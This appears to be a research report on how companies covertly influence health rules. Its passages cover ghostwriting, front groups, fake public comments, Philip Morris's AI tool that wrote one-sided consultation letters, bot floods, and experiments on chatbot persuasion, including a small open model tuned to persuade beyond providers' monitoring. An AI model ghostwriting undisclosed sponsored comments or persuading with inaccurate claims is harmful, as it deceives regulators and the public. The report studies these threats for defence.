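| Task | Sugar foundation | Coca-Cola | Opioid makers | Wyeth | Monsanto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a body | Used its own trade body | New network, $1.5 million | Paid existing groups, nearly $9 million | No record | No record |
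| Recruit experts | Harvard scientists, $6,500 | Academics, some with large grants | Professional societies | Academics who signed drafts | Three scientists |
| Write texts | The scientists did | Planned policy papers | Unbranded campaigns; the groups wrote their own | DesignWrite, $20,000 to $25,000 a paper | Staff, according to one email |
| Find apparent citizens | No record | No record | Real patients | No record | No record |
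| Place material | A leading medical journal | Plans for journalists, bloggers and officials | Schools, doctors, policy debates | Journals and medical meetings | A journal that regulators read |
| Watch opponents | No record | Proposal to counter "extreme solutions" | No record | Articles against rival drugs | No record |

All five relied on someone with more credibility than the company, usually a scientist or doctor, and in each case at least part of the audience did not know about the company's funding or its role in the writing. The cases differ most in who wrote the texts. The sugar foundation let its scientists write, whereas Wyeth and, apparently, Monsanto controlled the writing and published it under other people's names. Only Coca-Cola created a new organisation. None of the five seems to have faked support from ordinary citizens, which was a large part of the tobacco industry's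 work, perhaps because journals and expert committees mattered more to these companies than public opinion did.

Wyeth's papers also combined two tactics for the same product, the overstated certainty associated with drug companies and the doubt associated with cigarette makers. Its ghostwritten reviews called the evidence for heart benefits compelling, while those on breast cancer described the epidemiology as conflicting or inconclusive.

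One industry's methods could plausibly reach another when people and contractors move between them. Robert Hockett, for example, had worked for the sugar industry before the tobacco companies' research committee hired him. When Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985, it installed tobacco executives there, according to *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*. DesignWrite advertised that it had worked on 500 clinical papers, and its clients' drugs included treatments for epilepsy and anaemia. The General Foods example concerns marketing and product design, so it doesn't show that covert methods moved too. Still, a planner can learn something from which intermediary a company hires.

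### Snowdon's criticism

Christopher Snowdon thinks comparisons of this sort prove very little, because any serious campaign uses most of the same tactics. His discussion paper *The Corporate Playbook* (2025), written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, starts from six tactics that researchers drew in 2014 from the tobacco industry's record: supplying information (which includes lobbying and paying for research), building alliances, proposing alternatives to regulation, using the law, splitting or discrediting opponents, and offering financial incentives.

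Snowdon tests this on the campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban, using accounts by staff of the pressure group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH). The campaigners lobbied ministers and commissioned research, which both count as supplying information. They also built a coalition, tried to split pubs from cigarette companies, and threatened employers with legal action. They pressed for a ban with almost no exemptions in place of the partial one in the Labour Party's 2005 manifesto, which Snowdon counts as proposing an alternative. The campaign therefore used five of the six tactics, all but financial incentives, which researchers have also failed to find in the baby formula and dairy industries.

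Snowdon's second objection is about method. A 2023 review lists 35 papers on the political activity of "unhealthy commodity industries", and none has a control group of harmless or beneficial industries. When researchers do study other industries, such as medicines or food delivery, they find the same tactics. The World Health Organization's European office wrote in 2024 that makers of cigarettes and of lifesaving medicines use a similar playbook. Snowdon takes this as a sign that the playbook is just what companies do in a democracy.

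He also says the model has "no predictive power". If companies always use the same tactics, the tactics cannot explain why they win some fights and lose others. He gives the example of an Australian study that blamed the alcohol industry's influence when the government did not require warning labels about drinking in pregnancy. The study drew on five industry submissions and none of the 87 from other people and groups, so it could not show what had influenced the government.

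The institute has an interest in this argument because it has received money from the tobacco industry. It does not publish a list of its donors, but British American Tobacco has acknowledged funding it, as *The Observer* reported in 2013. This does not show that a tobacco company paid for Snowdon's paper, and the paper has no statement about the institute's funding that would help a reader decide. His point about control groups is correct regardless of who funded the paper.

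### The reply

Snowdon is right that the list is too loose, but it is loose because it mixes open tactics with hidden ones. In a table comparing the industry's tactics with those of health campaigners, he pairs "creating front groups" with "Mobilising coalition and potential supporters". A coalition whose members sign their names is different from a front group. ASH's staff described their campaign in *The Guardian* in 2006 and in a journal in 2007, whereas Philip Morris tried to hide its link to its coalition, TASSC. Nearly everything Snowdon quotes from ASH would pass the three tests for sponsor, speaker and truth, but some part of each of the five cases above would fail.

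Snowdon accepts that cigarette makers suppressed evidence, but says there is "little to no evidence" that the food, alcohol and gambling industries did the same. There is at least one example from the food industry. UCSF's *Sugar Industry Suppressed Evidence of Health Risks of Sucrose* (2017) describes Project 259, an animal study that the Sugar Research Foundation funded. When early results suggested that sugar might be linked to heart disease and bladder cancer, the foundation ended the project and published nothing. Snowdon cites the historians Johns and Oppenheimer against such parallels. Kearns and colleagues raised the experiment in a published exchange with them, but the historians' response defends the 1967 review and doesn't address Project 259. The project was a single animal study with preliminary results, so it gave the foundation much weaker evidence of harm than the cigarette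 companies had about cancer.

The evidence on alcohol is about omission. *Alcohol industry conflicts of interest* (Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and Knai, 2025) shows that cancer is missing from a health graphic by Drinkaware Ireland, an industry-funded charity, and from a teachers' workbook by another body with industry funding. Leaving cancer off a health graphic is less serious than hiding a laboratory result, but it still misleads readers who trust the graphic to list the main risks.

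Two reviews from 2026 argue that the pattern extends beyond tobacco. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes three mechanisms that appear in the internal documents of six industries: influence over science, regulators and public beliefs. Its most striking example outside tobacco is PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In 1980, the manufacturers DuPont and 3M learned that two of eight employees who had been pregnant while working at DuPont had given birth to children with eye or facial defects. DuPont told its staff that it knew of no evidence of exposure at harmful levels.

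That is the kind of suppression Snowdon attributes only to tobacco and a few others, so it weakens his claim that tobacco was special. The review has no control group, because the researchers chose six industries they already regarded as harmful. It also isn't independent support on sugar, because Kearns co-wrote it and it repeats her group's reading of the 1967 case without mentioning the dispute.

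Maani and colleagues, in the *Annual Review of Public Health*, avoid the loose list by focusing on disinformation, which excludes lobbying and coalition-building unless they involve lying. They also discuss "prebunking", or warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it, which only works if the arguments are predictable. A threat model needs the same kind of prediction, since it has to identify which methods a company might use and what traces they would leave, whereas Snowdon mainly objects that nobody can predict who will win.

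He suggests that any industry would behave the same way under similar pressure. If so, a threat model should cover more companies, including vaccine makers and hospital chains, although he does not draw this conclusion.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

A harder version of the control-group problem is that the record contains few companies that never ran a covert campaign. Lawsuits exposed Wyeth and Monsanto, a senator's questions exposed the opioid payments, and a newspaper and an information request exposed Coca-Cola. Lawyers and journalists usually look where they already suspect something, and companies that never ran a covert campaign give them little reason to look.

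This can mislead badly. Suppose 1,000 companies sell products that affect health, courts have opened the files of 50, and 40 of those files show a covert campaign. We couldn't conclude that four in five of all the companies run covert campaigns, because two very different overall rates could produce the same 50 files.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that ran a covert campaign | 100 | 800 |
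| Of those, files that courts opened | 40 | 40 |
| Companies that did not | 900 | 200 |
| Of those, files that courts opened | 10 | 10 |
| Share of opened files that show a campaign | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all companies that ran one | 10% | 80% |

In World A, injured customers sue, and courts open the files of 40 per cent of the offenders but only about 1 per cent of the other companies. In World B, courts open the files of 5 per cent of companies, whatever they did. An analyst cannot tell from the opened files which world is real. Fugh-Berman faces the same limit with ghostwriting. The Wyeth papers prove that dozens of medical journal articles had a hidden writer, but nobody knows the total.

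So a threat model can use the five cases for methods, prices and traces. They show that a covert campaign is possible in an industry, and that makers of useful products run them too. They are almost no help in estimating how likely a particular company is to run one, so any estimate should be a wide range, labeled as a judgment.

### A sample that would answer the question

Researchers would have to choose the companies before knowing how they behaved. They could list every company that, in a few countries over ten years, faced the same kind of threat, such as a government proposal to ban, tax or restrict one of its main products. The list should include makers of medicines, vaccines and medical devices. Charities, unions and campaign groups that took part in the same debates would serve as the control group that Snowdon asks for. The researchers would then run identical searches on every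 company and group, covering lobbying registers, payment databases, consultation responses and information requests to public universities, and apply the same three tests to what they found.

Starting from payments brings in research that never caused a scandal, and some payment records are already public. In late 2015 and early 2016, Coca-Cola published lists of the experts it had funded in six countries, and the study that reported Blair's grants used them to find those experts' papers. A weakness of these lists is that the company wrote them. In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act provides a second starting point by requiring drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors, though it does not cover payments to patient groups. Files that courts open for reasons unrelated to a covert campaign, such as a bankruptcy or a patent dispute, would also help.

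A modest sample would be useful. If researchers checked 60 companies and found no covert campaign, they could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 5 per cent, using the standard approximation of three divided by the sample size. The searches would miss some campaigns, however, and if they caught only half, the limit would rise to about 10 per cent. Finding campaigns in 15 of the 60 would be more informative, because the researchers could then see whether those 15 faced larger losses than the others or had hired the same public relations firms.

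## Checking what companies have already done with generative AI

The clearest evidence that companies have used generative AI to influence health rules comes from public consultations. Governments publish the responses, so journalists and researchers can download tens of thousands of them and look for patterns. If a company used a language model to draft a review article for a professor to sign, outsiders would have nothing comparable to search. We therefore can't tell from the known cases whether consultations are a small part of what companies do with these tools or nearly all of it.

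### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, the ones Randolph May described to ACUS. New York Attorney General Letitia James investigated them and reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

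The broadband companies' campaign for the repeal produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments and cost them $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents a comment. The money paid for lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to offer small rewards, such as gift cards, to people who agreed to put their names to a comment. Instead, they mostly used names and addresses they already had to file comments without those people's knowledge. Three of the firms later paid a total of $4.4 million to settle with James. She did not find that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, but she found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

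Another 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student filed 7.7 million of these with a program that supplied invented names. James's investigators could not identify who filed the other 1.6 million.

The broadband campaign's comments clearly fail the speaker test. They also fail the sponsorship test, because they appeared to the FCC to come from private citizens when a trade campaign was behind them. The student's comments fail the speaker test too, but he had no product to protect, so he isn't a commercial actor.

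These counts are a useful baseline for judging what AI adds. One student and one trade campaign together filed more than 16 million fake comments without a language model, so a health ministry that receives 80,000 responses can't infer from the number alone that AI was involved. The baseline also shows that a company can pay contractors for genuine signatures and receive forged ones, because the contractors earn more by skipping the work of collecting real ones.

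Formulaic wording made these older campaigns easier to detect. In *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017), Jeff Kao showed that about 1.3 million comments followed a single template, in which software had swapped synonyms phrase by phrase. Once he had worked out the template, he could find the comments built on it.

### How Philip Morris's tool worked

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, is revising the directives on tobacco products and tobacco advertising. It wants tighter rules for e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. Such alternatives to cigarettes now account for about 40 per cent of the revenue of Philip Morris International (PMI).

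The Commission consulted the public in two ways in 2026, and press reports often treat them as one. The first was a call for evidence, in which anyone who registered could write freely in a text box. PMI's tool wrote text for this call, which drew 82,087 responses, 89 per cent of them from citizens, according to Beckett's *A story of two consultations*. The second was a questionnaire, which closed on 14 August with about 41,700 responses. Beckett is not neutral, because he writes for Clearing the Air, a website that defends nicotine alternatives and encouraged consumers to take part, but his total for the call for evidence is consistent with other reports.

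The campaign's slogan was "Your Voice Your Choice". Yellow posters in tobacco shops carried a QR code that led to the tool, and so did the website of IQOS, PMI's brand of heated tobacco. PMI also emailed its customers, and its name appeared only in small print, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French association. The committee was summarising an investigation by the Dutch public broadcaster NOS and the Dutch investigative programme Pointer.

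NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated* (2026) gives the fullest English account of that investigation. Visitors answered questions about whether they smoked, which products they used and what they wanted from the rules. The tool then wrote a first-person comment, ready to send to the Commission.

Unlike users of an ordinary chatbot, visitors could not ask for whatever they liked, so the menu decided most of the content. It offered 12 "important aspects", 11 of which produced arguments against stricter rules, leaving one for visitors who wanted tighter limits. All of the optional "further concerns" were also critical of regulation.

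NOS and Pointer also ran automated tests of the tool. Its texts often included arguments that the tester had not selected, for instance that strict rules could backfire or that the alternatives do less harm than cigarettes. The National Committee Against Smoking counts at least 50 such cases. Without the total number of test runs, we can't calculate a rate.

### What NOS and Pointer counted

The investigators ran more than 65,000 responses from 15 EU countries through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and also used their own statistical models. Several of the figures differ between reports, but *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes Pointer's article directly, including its figures of 35 per cent for the 15 countries and 71 per cent for the Netherlands.

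| Figure | Versions in print | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the call for evidence | 82,087 (Beckett); 88,000 (National Committee Against Smoking); "more than 80,000" elsewhere | 82,087 |
| Share fully written by AI, 15 countries | 35% (NL Times); about 30% (Dutch News) | 35%, Pointer's own figure, or about 22,500 texts |
| Options on the menu | 12 "important aspects", 11 against (NL Times); 11 in all, one in favour (National Committee Against Smoking); around 50 ready-made responses (Torbidoni) | 12; the 50 may count every choice in the tool |
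| Dutch responses from PMI's tool | 370 with high confidence, or nine in ten (NL Times); more than 700 (Dutch News) | At least 370 |

The Dutch figures need the most care. The investigators examined 786 responses from the Netherlands and judged that 71 per cent, about 560, were almost certainly written entirely by AI. If "nine in ten" refers to all 786, about 700 came from the tool, which is more than the number judged to be fully AI-written. Both figures could be right if some users rewrote the text enough that Pangram no longer judged it entirely artificial, but kept the tool's arguments. In that case about 140 people edited their comments, which helps PMI's defence. Or "nine in ten" may refer only to the AI-written responses, which would mean about 500 came from the tool.

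The safer figure is the 370 responses that the investigators linked to the tool with high confidence, 47 per cent of the Dutch total. Only six of them supported tighter rules, but a campaign that recruits in tobacco shops will mostly find people who oppose tobacco rules. Eunews reported in July that 90 per cent of all the responses raised objections.

Those 370 comments are also less than half of one per cent of the 82,087. The National Committee Against Smoking says a large majority of the AI-written texts in the whole sample came from PMI's tool, and that 68 per cent of French responses were AI-written. The French share is plausible, since NL Times ranks France just below the Netherlands. The link to PMI is less secure outside the Netherlands because, as the committee points out, AI-written text can also come from citizens who asked ChatGPT for help.

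Pointer's article went further and attributed the huge number of responses largely to an AI model, but its own figures don't support this. Without the 22,500 flagged texts, there would still have been more than 42,000 responses from the 15 countries, while 97 per cent of such consultations draw fewer than 1,000. The posters and emails may well have prompted people to write their own responses, but that would be an effect of advertising.

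An earlier consultation supports the same point. The Commission received 85,513 responses in 2010, when it last prepared to revise the tobacco products directive. That was slightly more than in 2026, and long before generative AI chatbots were available. Tobacco Tactics' *TPD* page shows that almost two-thirds came from Italy and Poland, where petition campaigns were popular. It also describes an internal PMI presentation, leaked in 2013, with a graph that marks most of the responses as "known" to the company. Only 2,320 responses were openly identified as coming from the industry. "Known" could mean that PMI had organised the responses or merely that it had a way to count them.

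So PMI, or the industry around it, could probably have reached 80,000 without AI. The tool helped by making the comments read like separate people's opinions. Industry opponents were apparently still using copies a few months earlier. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026), a University of Bath conference paper, found clusters of near-identical submissions to a consultation held in September and October 2025.

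### The company's defence

PMI says it designed the tool to make it easier for individuals to take part in public consultations. At launch, it said that users remained in control, could edit the text, and alone decided whether to send anything. It repeated this after the investigation and accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they disliked. It told Dutch News that it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable, and denied steering responses in any direction. Massimo Andolina, who heads PMI's European region, argued that calling such a tool manipulative means questioning whether one legitimate side of the debate may be heard (Magenta, 2026, *Criticism of the EU Commission over the public consultation on tobacco*).

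This defence is stronger than it first looks. Writing to the European Commission is hard for people who aren't used to official prose, and few would call a charity's template letter sinister. These rules affect many people, and Zaruk's *EU Nicotine Consultations* argues that policymakers should listen to the former smokers and vape shops behind the submissions. Dutch News called the responses fake "citizen" comments, but nobody has shown that PMI invented any respondents, and as far as the published evidence goes, real people submitted the responses.

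The company's allies say the Commission also steered people. Riccardo Polosa, a professor of internal medicine at the University of Catania, told Magenta (2026), in *Tobacco*, that the official questionnaire was needlessly complex and seemed to push participants towards pre-defined options. Beckett says he supports plain packaging for cigarettes but opposes bans on the products that helped him quit, and that the questionnaire gave him no way to say both, so he disagreed with a general statement that protective measures benefit society. The Commission counted him among 22,964 people who appear to oppose such measures.

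But these complaints are about the questionnaire. The call for evidence had an open text box, where Beckett or anyone else could explain that view. The box was the one channel that let people say what they liked, and PMI's tool put a multiple-choice form in front of it, with 11 of the 12 options on one side.

Being able to edit the text matters only if people did so. If Pangram is right that 71 per cent of the Dutch comments were entirely AI-written, most users changed little or nothing. They may have read the text and agreed with it, as people do when they sign a petition, or they may have sent it unread. PMI owned the tool, so it may have records of how many people edited their text and which options they picked. Published totals would be better evidence of how people used the tool than any outside analysis.

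The added arguments are harder to excuse. PMI may not have planned them, because language models tend to elaborate, and a model told to write a persuasive letter from two ticked boxes is likely to add a third point. The instructions PMI gave the model would show whether it did, but they are not public. Either way, a user who ticked "flavours" could have sent the Commission a claim about relative harm that they had never considered.

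Rik Joosen, who studies EU lobbying at Leiden University, told NL Times that the tool got citizens to participate, but not fully in their own voice.

### The official response

The Commission said it was very concerned and condemned what it called the industry's alleged attempts to steer responses. According to Dutch News, it also promised to take AI campaigns into account when weighing the comments. It is unclear what that meant in practice. Beckett reports that the Commission's summary in October covered only the questionnaire and ignored the call for evidence, and he thinks this was because the answers were inconvenient. The Commission may also have left them out because of the AI-written texts, or because the two exercises were procedurally separate. In August, Magenta expected the legislative proposal by the end of 2026. Its text should show whether the Commission used anything from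 the call for evidence.

If officials discount the whole set of comments, the vapers who wrote their own will lose the most, because nobody can easily separate theirs from the rest.

The Dutch reacted faster. On 5 June a group of doctors and health charities complained to the Advertising Code Committee (RCC), which judges complaints about advertisements in the Netherlands. NL Times' *Dutch doctors file complaint against Philip Morris over misleading ad campaign* (2026) reports that they accused PMI of using the tool to steer opinion and unduly influence European rules. Six days later members of parliament proposed two motions. *Motie van het lid Krul c.s* (Krul, 2026) called the campaign a highly undesirable and improper way for the industry to influence policy. The other motion asked the government to press the Commission to examine the tool's contributions critically.

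The RCC ruled in August that PMI had broken the Dutch ban on tobacco advertising, according to Nieuws.nl's *RCC hekelt Philip Morris-campagne tegen EU-tabaksregels* (2026). PMI had argued that the campaign was neutral, factual communication. The committee disagreed because the flyer, poster and website consistently presented the newer products as "better" and "less harmful" and treated any limit on them as a threat to personal freedom. It also found that the campaign and the AI tool strongly steered people, according to TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026). *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* (Comiteau, 2026) adds that the committee objected to PMI paying for and owning the text generator, and held that framing the statements as a call to join a consultation did not make them less commercial.

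The RCC's reported reasoning concerns advertising for tobacco products, and a leaflet written by a person with the same praise would have broken the same ban. The ruling is therefore narrower than its supporters suggest. Wanda de Kanter, who chairs the youth smoking prevention foundation that backed the complaint, told TabakNee, which belongs to the foundation, that influencing people with AI is a criminal offence. The RCC recommended not advertising this way again and imposed no fine. By then the tool was already offline, and the campaign's website only pointed visitors to the questionnaire. A company selling a product that it may legally advertise, such as a food supplement, could run a similar tool without this ban applying.

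Other complaints are open. The doctors' lawyers complained to the Dutch data protection authority that the tool had collected sensitive information about people's nicotine use, and an alliance of health charities complained to the product safety authority, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Netherlands* (2026).

On 2 December de Kanter's foundation also filed a criminal complaint accusing PMI of forgery and fraud. The complaint is mainly about the health claims PMI makes for heated tobacco, not AI, and quotes the RCC ruling as one example of repeated breaches of the advertising ban (Pascoe, 2026, *Anti-smoking campaigners file complaint against Philip Morris*). Prosecutors have not said whether they will take up the complaint. The foundation's previous complaint against tobacco makers, in 2016, did not lead to a prosecution.

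### British American Tobacco

The claim that PMI was not alone comes largely from one sentence in a motion of 11 June. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, Oosterhuis and Krul, 2026) stated that other manufacturers, such as British American Tobacco, use a similar AI tool. It gave no evidence, which is normal because motions state each premise in a line. Magenta wrote on the same day that PMI, British American Tobacco and Clearing the Air had all launched campaigns encouraging consumers to respond, and that part of this effort relied on AI tools. Her only example of such a tool was PMI's.

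A reviewer should therefore treat the British American Tobacco campaign as reported and its AI tool as alleged. The allegation would not be hard to check. NOS and Pointer recognised PMI's texts partly because they could use PMI's tool and compare its output with the published comments. Anyone with saved copies of the alleged tool's output could make the same comparison.

### Applying the three tests to the EU case

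Whether the campaign passes the sponsorship test depends on the audience. PMI announced the platform publicly, and its name was on the campaign in small print, so a careful customer could have found out who was behind it. But PMI wanted to influence the Commission, which received what NL Times calls apparently individual responses. A comment that reaches the Commission without the sponsor's name fails the test. A line at the end of each text saying that the writer had used a Philip Morris tool would have fixed the problem.

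The speaker test gives a mixed result. A real person sent each comment, so this case is very different from the invented nurse or the forged comments of 2017. Where the tool added a reason that the user had not chosen, though, PMI is partly the speaker, even though the comment says "I". The tool did this in the investigators' tests, but nobody knows how many real comments contain such a reason or how many senders noticed it.

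Whether the claims are true is the least clear. PMI's research shows that heating tobacco releases much less of some harmful substances than burning it does, and its website lists 54 of them. Pascoe reports that the website does not mention the substances that heating releases in larger amounts. Gizelle Baker, who leads PMI's scientific research, replied that all the information is on the company's scientific website. She conceded that there is no long-term evidence on health effects, and said that people who switch to the products are exposed to far smaller amounts of harmful material, but that the products are not risk-free. A citizen's comment that calls the products "less harmful" is therefore plausible, but more confident than PMI's own head of research would allow.

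The campaign counts as an influence operation because failing one test is enough, but it is mild compared with TASSC or the broadband comments. It is worth studying closely because it succeeded in looking like ordinary participation. PMI could run it openly and defend it publicly, which no company could do with a campaign that used 9,000 invented citizens.

### The gas appliance emails in California

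In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters towards electric ones. Opponents had sent the agency more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and advertises it as AI-powered. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the campaign in February 2026. The case is borderline for this report because a furnace isn't a health product, but the rules were meant to reduce pollution that damages people's lungs, and gas and appliance companies had income at stake.

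It is unclear what AI did in this campaign. "AI-powered" may mean that a language model wrote every email in a different voice, or that software chose whom to contact or suggested a better subject line. The number of emails doesn't show which, because campaign software was sending letters in the tens of thousands long before language models. A reviewer who had the emails could start by checking how many share whole sentences. If most do, AI probably added little to the writing.

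The speaker test looks more worrying here than in the EU case. According to the newspaper, agency staff contacted some of the named senders, and a few replied that they had not written. If they were right, someone used their names without consent, as the lead generators did in 2017. But people do forget clicking a button on a petition page, and a handful of replies is weak evidence about 20,000 emails. The sponsor test also remains unsettled, because CiviClick is an intermediary, and knowing who supplied the software doesn't show who paid. The truth of the emails can't be judged without their texts.

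The emails could have defeated the rules, since two members changing sides would have reversed the vote. But residents and businesses also objected openly to the cost, and some board members may have made up their minds early. Attributing the defeat to the emails is an inference from timing, which is the weakest kind of evidence in the tobacco archive too.

### The bots in the British consultation

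An older case came to light in October 2026. In 2023 the UK government consulted on creating a "smokefree generation" and on youth vaping, and received almost 120,000 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care classified 77 per cent of them as fraudulent and generated by bots, and excluded them, as Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. That would be about 92,000, leaving about 28,000. Nearly all the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) puts the share at 76 per cent. The researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, believe this is the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

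Bowthorpe's headline uses the term "AI bots", but the department labelled the responses only as bot-generated. A bot can tick the same boxes on an online form thousands of times without a language model. So this case is strong evidence of automation but weak evidence of generative AI.

The British case clearly fails the speaker test, because no real person was speaking in the excluded responses. Its sponsor is unknown. Vape makers and sellers had an obvious interest in the result, but an angry customer with some programming skill might have had one too. In the net neutrality case, one student with no commercial interest produced a far larger number of fake comments. Listing the British case in a threat model as a tobacco or vape company's operation would therefore be a guess.

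The British case is very different from the European one because the department could remove these responses before its analysis. Officials can justify deleting a bot's answer more easily than deleting a comment that a real shopkeeper sent with a company's help, and the Commission has not published a rule for weighing such comments.

### Proved, alleged and unknown

"Proved" here means that an official body has made a finding, or that someone has published evidence that others can check or that the company accepts. Another team could repeat most of the count in the EU case because the comments are public, but it could not repeat the tests of the tool, which is now offline.

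| Case | Proved | Alleged or likely | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Nearly 18 million fake comments; 8.5 million from a campaign that broadband companies paid for; its organisers ignored warning signs | None | Who filed 1.6 million of the fakes |
| UK smokefree consultation, 2023 | The department excluded 77% of responses as automated | Use of generative AI | Who ran the bots |
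| California gas appliances, 2025 | Over 20,000 emails through CiviClick; a 7 to 5 vote | Some senders did not write | What AI did; whether the emails changed votes |
| EU call for evidence, 2026 | PMI ran the tool; it broke the Dutch advertising ban, according to the RCC | 35% of 65,000 responses fully AI-written; most Dutch ones from the tool; a similar tool at British American Tobacco | How many users edited; why the tool added arguments; any effect on the rules |

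The 35 per cent is in the middle column because it comes from a detector, and detectors make mistakes. The evidence linking 370 Dutch comments to the tool is stronger, because the investigators compared the comments with the tool's own output, but the link is still their attribution. PMI has not disputed that people used its tool to send comments, but it disputes what that means.

Of the four cases, only the EU one shows a known company supplying generative AI to produce comments on a health rule. One case is a weak basis for estimating how often companies do this, but it gives better evidence of how they can do it. PMI found real customers through its own shops and website, gave them a menu of choices that mostly led to the same position, and used a language model to turn their clicks into separate letters. Apart from the model, PMI already had what it used for each step.

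## Estimating how far AI can persuade the public

Most of the customers who used Philip Morris's comment tool probably opposed stricter tobacco rules already, so the company did not have to change their minds. A threat model also needs to estimate what happens when a company tries to change minds or get people to act. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly on political questions. Their chatbots changed opinions a good deal within about ten minutes, but the researchers paid people to take part.

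### How a persuasion experiment works

A typical experiment asks people how far they agree with a statement, such as "The government should ban flavoured vapes". A computer then randomly assigns each person either to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which might chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in everything except whether they heard the argument, so the difference between their average final ratings is an estimate of the argument's effect.

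Researchers report effects in two units, and one of them, the percentage point, has two meanings. In some experiments it is one step on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, so an effect of 10 points means that the average rating rose by 10. Everyone could have moved 10 points, or one person in five could have moved 50 while the rest did not change. In other experiments it measures the share of people who do something, such as sign a petition, so an effect of 10 points means that 10 more people in every hundred signed.

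The other unit, the standard deviation, measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. It lets researchers compare questions that use different scales. If the answers form a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 64 per cent of it, while an effect of 0.034 moves them to above about 51 per cent.

### Conversation, facts and accuracy

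*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, further than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

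Tailoring the argument to each person added less than half a point on average. A company's customer database is therefore probably more useful for reaching people than for deciding what to say to them.

Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It made conversations 27 per cent more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade, but also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts instruction, an automated fact-check rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. In a separate test, telling a model to make things up led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive.

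This matters for the truth test because a marketing manager could ask a model for a fact-based case for heated tobacco without intending to lie. If the model were as inaccurate about health as GPT-4o was about politics, more than a third of its claims would be wrong.

A company would not need a leading AI firm's product either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, which anyone can download and run, and trained a second model to pick its most promising reply at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. AI companies could not detect such a campaign by monitoring their own users.

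### AI against professional persuaders

Companies already pay people to persuade the public, as Philip Morris did through the National Smokers Alliance, so uplift depends on how AI compares with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations about UK policies and charitable giving. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table gives the results for the policy questions.

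| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best of 1,154 online workers, chosen by tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment stopped people from pasting in prepared answers, which a real campaign would let its staff do. Canvassers may also have advantages in person that they lose when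 typing.

In the last experiment, AI also increased donations more than the canvassers did. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, although their firm had spent years collecting for that charity.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That decay is a serious problem for a company trying to change what a country thinks about alcohol, but it matters much less to one that needs signatures before a consultation closes in six weeks.

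### Getting people to act

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions from groups such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second. The conversations took about seven minutes.

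The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from existing supporters. The facts strategy, which was among the best for changing opinions, gained the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment, at 16.2 per hundred. A mixture of all the strategies gained the most, at 23.7. Across models and strategies, success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. So results about attitudes are a poor guide to how well a chatbot would recruit people to comment on a rule.

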